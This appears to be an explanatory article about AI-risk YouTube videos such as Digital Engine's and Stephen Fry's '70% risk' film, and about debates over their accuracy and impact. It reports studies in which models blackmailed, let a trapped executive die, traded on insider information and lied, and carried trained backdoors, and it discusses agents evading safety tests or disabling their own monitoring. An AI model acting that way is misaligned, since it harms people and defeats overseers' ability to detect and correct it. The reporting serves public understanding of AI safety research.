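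Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had deliberately left the models few options between failing and doing harm, and that putting the important facts close together may have made blackmail look like the obvious next move in the story. They knew of no such behavior in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in less than 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This could mean that models behave worse when the stakes appear real, which would make the study more worrying.

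The "kill" almost certainly comes from a second scenario in the same study. A fictional executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. The researchers called this setup extremely contrived.

The makers don't say in their description whose death the title refers to. The one real-world candidate is a case in Libya, where drones capable of attacking without an operator hunted retreating fighters, according to a 2021 report by a United Nations panel. But the panel didn't confirm that such a drone had killed anyone, and the events took place five years before the video appeared.

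Other creators have told the story similarly. In a video transcribed on Cockatoo, the narrator says that an AI "literally tried to murder a company employee". The narrator then calls the test an "experimental sting operation", which is more accurate because the researchers wrote a story that gave the AI a victim, a motive and the means.

### What a backflip shows

In February 2026 the makers published a short titled "Atlas robot acrobatics show we're close to disaster". Its description only links to their January video, which they say shows "the first cases of AI and robots turning on us".

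Acrobatics are good evidence of how well a robot can move, because landing a flip takes strong, light motors and software that corrects the robot's balance many times a second. Progress has been fast. In the *Max Tegmark* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Tegmark contrasted Boston Dynamics' dancing robots with an MIT robot that, only a few years earlier, had fallen on its face while getting out of a car.

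The robot clips are weaker evidence of how much a robot decides for itself. Engineers normally choose the routine in advance, often from recordings of a person's movements, and train the robot's software in simulation to reproduce it. A company can film many attempts and publish the best one. People may also be operating the robot remotely, as Tesla's staff did for part of an Optimus demonstration in October 2024. A viewer can't judge a robot's autonomy without knowing who chose the task, whether anyone was at the controls and how the robot copes in a place it has never seen.

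Footage of a robot doing a flip is no evidence about the robot's goals. The same body could run software that stops whenever its operator tells it to, or software that ignores the operator. Agile robots would make a hostile AI more dangerous without making one more likely.

The January video may include InsideAI's shooting stunt, since the two titles are so similar, but its description doesn't confirm this. PC Gamer reported that InsideAI encouraged the robot to shoot. A robot that shoots someone who encouraged it to has poor safeguards, which is a good reason not to arm it, but it hasn't turned on anyone.

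### How the warnings have aged

Alarmed experts are easier to find now than when these videos appeared. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and worked on the blackmail study, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios also published *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a headline that would fit a Digital Engine video. Still, giving extinction a 10% chance is different from predicting it, which is what "top experts" were doing according to the channel's July 2025 title.

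The warnings about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are harder to judge in hindsight. On 1 August 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a newsletter titled "The most urgent warning shot yet". Its subjects included a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and a call by more than 1,000 AI company employees for an option to slow down. The institute campaigns on extinction risk, so its headline isn't neutral evidence.

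The OpenAI incident may weaken the reassurance that Lynch and colleagues could give in 2025, but how much depends on what the AI was doing. "Loss of control" could mean that an agent switched off its own monitoring because the monitoring was slowing its task, which would fit a mild form of instrumental convergence. It could also mean that the agent misread an instruction and deleted the wrong files, which would be a failure of competence.

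## The "70% risk" video and the dispute over whether such videos inform or mislead

The fullest public argument about videos like Digital Engine's is over "The $100B plan with 70% risk of killing us all", a 16-minute film from mid-2024 narrated by Stephen Fry. Digital Engine probably didn't publish it. One person who follows AI safety closely thought the film was the best introduction for newcomers, and another thought it would mislead them.

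### Who published it

The publisher was almost certainly Pindex, an education venture whose team overlaps with Digital Engine's. Viewers who looked into the channel found that Fry had apparently co-founded it and that some of its videos were seven years old. Those details fit Pindex, which was a month old when Marshall wrote about it in March 2016, but not Digital Engine, whose makers were still telling viewers in early 2022 that they were new to YouTube. Some viewers suspected that an AI had imitated Fry's voice, but there is little reason to think so because Fry had narrated for Pindex since its first film.

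Digital Engine had released its own video on the theme, "Why it's so hard to avoid our extinction from AI", on 6 June 2024. In the description, which LunarCrush preserves, the makers mentioned GPT-4o, cited an interview with Max Tegmark and linked to their AI chat records. The "$100B plan" is probably the leaked OpenAI project they had listed in April. The two videos may well draw on the same research, as a pair from August 2024 did.

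Nothing confirms that Fry's film and Digital Engine's video share a script, and at least one passage can't be in both. Fry's film includes an estimate from a model that came out during production, very probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released two weeks after Digital Engine uploaded its video. So criticism of Fry's film applies to Digital Engine only as far as the two videos are similar, except where the channel made the same claim itself.

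### The argument Fry narrates

Open Culture's *Stephen Fry Explains Why Artificial Intelligence Has a "70% Risk of Killing Us All"* (2024) summarizes the film. Its starting point is instrumental convergence, or what Fry calls "the logical AI subgoals to survive, deceive, and gain power". As an example of deception, Fry describes a simulation, set up by researchers, in which an AI invested in the stock market, traded on inside information and then lied about it.

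The next step in the argument is that AI agents form subgoals as they take on harder tasks, and people can't see these subgoals among the billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Fry adds that selection pressures lead AI to evade safety measures. For instance, a company that keeps the systems that pass its tests will keep those that behave well, but also any that are good at hiding bad behavior. Geoffrey Hinton extends the point to competition between AIs, which he expects the more aggressive and self-preserving ones to win.

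Stuart Russell has the most careful line, saying that people need to worry about machines "not because they're conscious, but because they're competent". Tegmark's line about "creepy, super-capable, amoral psychopaths" is much more memorable, but it encourages viewers to imagine a disturbed person, which Russell was trying to prevent.

In the film, Fry also presents the philosopher Nick Bostrom's counterargument that stopping AI could be a mistake, because something AI could have prevented might then wipe people out. Fry responds that nearly all the money for AI research goes into making systems more capable, and very little into safety. The film ends by asking people to point superintelligence in the right direction before rushing to build it. That request is milder than the title, since few people would ask only for a change of direction if a plan really had a 70% chance of killing everyone.

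### Asking chatbots for the odds

The 70% figure came from two chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, then among the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On-screen text in the film reads "70% chance of extinction" and attributes the figure to them.

The film itself contains the best evidence against treating this as a forecast. The newer model first gave a lower estimate, 40 to 50%. When the makers pressed it for a frank and realistic answer, it put humanity's chance of surviving at 30 to 40%, which means a 60 to 70% chance of extinction. The request for bluntness moved the estimate by about 20 percentage points although nothing about the world had changed, so viewers cannot tell which figure to rely on.

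The makers seem to have taken the second answer as the franker one. They could be right, because companies train chatbots to be tactful, and a tactful model might soften bad news. But in the writing that models learn from, people who ask for a blunt answer usually get an unwelcome one, so the request for bluntness could raise the number whatever the evidence. To find out which explanation is correct, someone would have to ask a model many questions whose answers later became known, with and without that request, and see which set of estimates was more accurate. A model's estimates might be worth taking seriously if they did well on such tests and didn't change much with the wording, but the film includes no results of that kind.

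The agreement between the two models adds little evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic trained them on much of the same public writing about AI.

Human estimates share some of these problems, since nobody can check them against past extinctions. But Hinton can explain the reasoning behind his 10–20% estimate, and critics can hold him accountable for it. Axios reported that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Both estimates are far below 70%, and either would have been easier to defend in a title.

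Open Culture soon ran a headline saying that Fry explains why AI carries a 70% risk, but the article never mentions that chatbots supplied the figure. If a professional writer who had watched the film left that out, many viewers probably remembered the percentage but forgot its source.

### What informed viewers thought

Someone shared the film's title and transcript on an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, describing the film as a high-production summary of the popular safety concerns. One reader called it succinct, accurate and "by a long way" the best introduction for laypeople they had found, better than anything in writing. But this reader had only listened to the audio, so they had missed the footage and on-screen text, which were among the things a later critic disliked most.

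A second reader went through the transcript and was surprised by how little was plainly wrong. They found one false claim, that OpenAI had gone back on a promise not to work with militaries. According to this reader, OpenAI had for a time barred military users from its programming interface and then changed its terms of service, but had never made a promise. The correction is fair but minor. Dropping a published ban is still a policy change on something many people care about, and the video could have reported it without accusing OpenAI of breaking a promise.

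The third reader was much more critical. They wrote partly for the sake of evenness, because the comments so far had all been positive and they thought forum members would have attacked an equally misleading video that argued the other way. Their objections were specific:

- The film cites an Anthropic study as finding that AI deception can be undetectable, although later work had shown a way to detect it.
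- It suggests that the work of Hinton and Ilya Sutskever was probably part of the AI's "risk calculations", which misrepresents how language models produce an answer.
- The makers seem to have chosen prompts to get frightening replies. In one chat record, they asked a model to restate its answer in a "more creative, conversational, entertaining, blunt, short" form, and the film quotes several replies of this sort.
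- The passage about the newer model's lower estimate is irresponsible and is no argument for extinction risk.
- Much of the footage seems designed to instill fear.

The complaint about the prompts is the most damaging because it applies to more than the 70% figure. A model asked to be entertaining and blunt will write something quotable, and viewers who see only the quotation will take it for the model's considered view. Digital Engine's makers had run into the same problem with GPT-3 in 2022. By 2024 they were at least regularly publishing chat records, and the critic found the prompt in such records.

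The complaint about undetectable deception also applies to Digital Engine. In the study, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. In February 2024 Digital Engine's makers cited it in a video description that included the phrase "Undetectable AI", and they later promoted the video as "Evidence AI is deceiving us", according to LunarCrush. That overstated the finding, since the researchers had built the deception themselves. But the channel had an excuse for "undetectable" that Fry's film lacked, because Anthropic's researchers didn't report until April that a simple test of a model's internal activity could reveal when it was about to misbehave. Even then, it was unclear whether the test would work on deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

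The critic conceded that anyone addressing the public has to trade some accuracy for clarity, entertainment and persuasion, and declined to argue about whether the film should exist. Their own written introduction to AI risk, which they said had not gone viral, avoided analogies and what forum members call symmetric weapons, methods of persuasion that work as well for false claims as for true ones.

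These readers disagreed less than their tone suggests. None of them disputed the main argument about subgoals, and the critic objected mostly to the evidence and imagery around it. The makers could have fixed nearly all of these problems, without making the film longer, by dropping the chatbots' estimates and describing two studies more carefully. The title would have been harder to give up, though even that may have lost the film some viewers. When someone posted the film to Hacker News, a site for technology news, it never reached the front page despite early votes, and one longtime user suspected that others had flagged it as clickbait.

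### Putting a number on a video's value

Whether a misleading video that reaches millions does more good than a careful one that reaches thousands depends on what counts as good. Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025) is an attempt to measure it, named after a charity evaluator. They proposed a unit called the quality-adjusted viewer minute and worked it out like this:

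Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population scores 1, and people with more influence or relevant skills score higher. Qf is fidelity, or how well a video gets an important message across. Abramovitch and Chen set the fidelity of the average AI safety video by Robert Miles at 1. If someone would swap ten minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.1. Qm is how closely a video's message matches the rater's aims, from −1 for the opposite of the desired message to 1 for exactly that message.

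A hypothetical 15-minute video with a million views, of which people watch a third on average, gets 1,000,000 × 15 × 1/3, or 5 million, minutes of viewing. If the other weights are 1, its score is 5 million at a fidelity of 1 and 500,000 at a fidelity of 0.1. At the lower fidelity, it would need ten million views to reach the same score. Alarming titles can increase views by about that factor, as Drew Spartz found after putting "murder" in one.

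The formula has no penalty for misinforming viewers. Abramovitch and Chen expected fidelity to range from 0.01 to 10, so even someone who comes away believing that two AIs calculated a 70% chance of extinction adds to the total. Qm can be negative, but it measures whether the rater likes the message, not whether it is true. A campaigner for a halt to AI development might give a video 1 and an AI investor −1, so the same 5 million minutes would count as a large benefit or a large harm.

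Abramovitch and Chen then divided the score by each channel's cost. They estimated that good AI safety channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 24 for a Super Bowl advertisement. They did not rate Digital Engine or Pindex, and commenters suggested adding several other channels but neither of these. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people, mostly at gatherings in San Francisco, to name AI safety YouTubers, so Digital Engine's absence may show only that its audience is elsewhere.

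If they had rated Digital Engine, one part of their method would have worked in its favor. They subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from a channel's costs, on the grounds that such income is a sign people want the content. Sponsors pay for at least part of Digital Engine's work, so the channel could have looked like excellent value per dollar even with a low fidelity score.

The early figures were unreliable. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, said their score of 18 minutes per dollar should have been 389, because the rating had undercounted viewing and overstated costs. Abramovitch accepted corrections to the data but stood by the costs, which included the value of Trazzi's unpaid time.

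### Minutes, emails and beliefs

Trazzi's deeper objection, made in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), is that viewer minutes are "the wrong proxy" if the aim is to get people to act. The main example is a video by the small channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A collaboration between the campaign group ControlAI and the much larger channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believed, from talking to the people involved, that it produced far fewer emails.

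Trazzi therefore proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what a video asks. By this measure, Digital Engine would score well if many viewers had signed the superintelligence statement it promoted in late 2025, but not if they had only watched the film. Trazzi acknowledged that counting clicks would miss someone who watches a video today and changes careers three years later. It also wouldn't show whether a viewer who sent an email understood the issue or was simply frightened.

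Other commenters on Abramovitch and Chen's work doubted that every minute a viewer watches is equally valuable. One argued that the hundredth minute matters far less than the first. Ranking the channels by views per dollar instead moved Trazzi's TikTok clips to first place. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted because of a video under a minute long.

There is some evidence that media coverage of AI risk changes beliefs. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such risks, wrote in the same discussion that it had surveyed people exposed to its articles and to some YouTube videos. On average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk and hadn't changed back when checked later. That is a large effect, if it holds outside a survey. The founder also estimated that the group had persuaded about 1.8 million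 people, but this relied mostly on newspapers' circulation figures, and the founder thought the estimated number of views might be too high.

A maker of interactive workshops reported a similar shift. At the start, about 10% of participants considered the AI revolution comparable in importance to the evolution of humans, and by the end about 40% did. They had just spent a session on the subject with the person asking the question, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected.

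Neither result shows whether alarm helps. To find out, researchers would need to present the same facts to two randomly chosen groups, adding menacing robots and a chatbot's 70% risk estimate for only one of them, then test what each group believed and did a month later. They would also need to check whether people had learned anything true. A viewer who moves from "AI is harmless" to "AI will probably kill us by 2030" would count as a success in a survey that measured only whether people changed their minds, even though most of the experts in Digital Engine's videos wouldn't go that far.

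### The skeptics' case in 2026

By April 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on the recruitment of influencers to warn about AI, the dispute had moved from the accuracy of individual videos to the campaign behind them. Influencers offer campaigners a much larger audience. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's SciShow got 1.8 million.

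According to the newspaper, experts who reject the predictions of doom argue that the predictions overestimate existing technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, said that money pouring into both camps had polarized the field when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. This objection is reasonable even for someone who thinks extinction is possible, because legislators have limited time.

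People with a stake in the industry made harsher accusations. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI was among those who linked "doomer" rhetoric to a Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about a book on superintelligence killing everyone. This is weak evidence about the effects of videos, since it involves one person and a book, but it is a reason for video makers to be careful about telling millions of people that a named company is about to kill them.

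Less alarming videos also draw criticism. An essay on fromjason.xyz attacks one of Green's videos for leaving the word "extinction" out of a one-sentence declaration by AI experts. The essayist suspected that Green wanted to worry viewers enough to send them to ControlAI's website, but not enough to make them ask questions. Fry's film, which put the threat of extinction in its title, drew the opposite complaint. Green told the Inquirer that they leaned toward thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us", which suggests the omission may have reflected their own doubts.

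None of these critics could trace public worry to a particular channel, and the surveys the Inquirer mentioned are of little use for doing so. Most Americans supported government rules for AI, but the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their concerns about the technology, behind jobs and human relationships. People who did worry about extinction could have picked up that worry in many places. The trailer for a documentary called The AI Doc had 5.8 million views on YouTube. 80,000 Hours had more than 3 million for a video about "MechaHitler" and 10 million for its film about superintelligence. In September, Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached more people in a few days than Digital Engine's most popular video had in four years.
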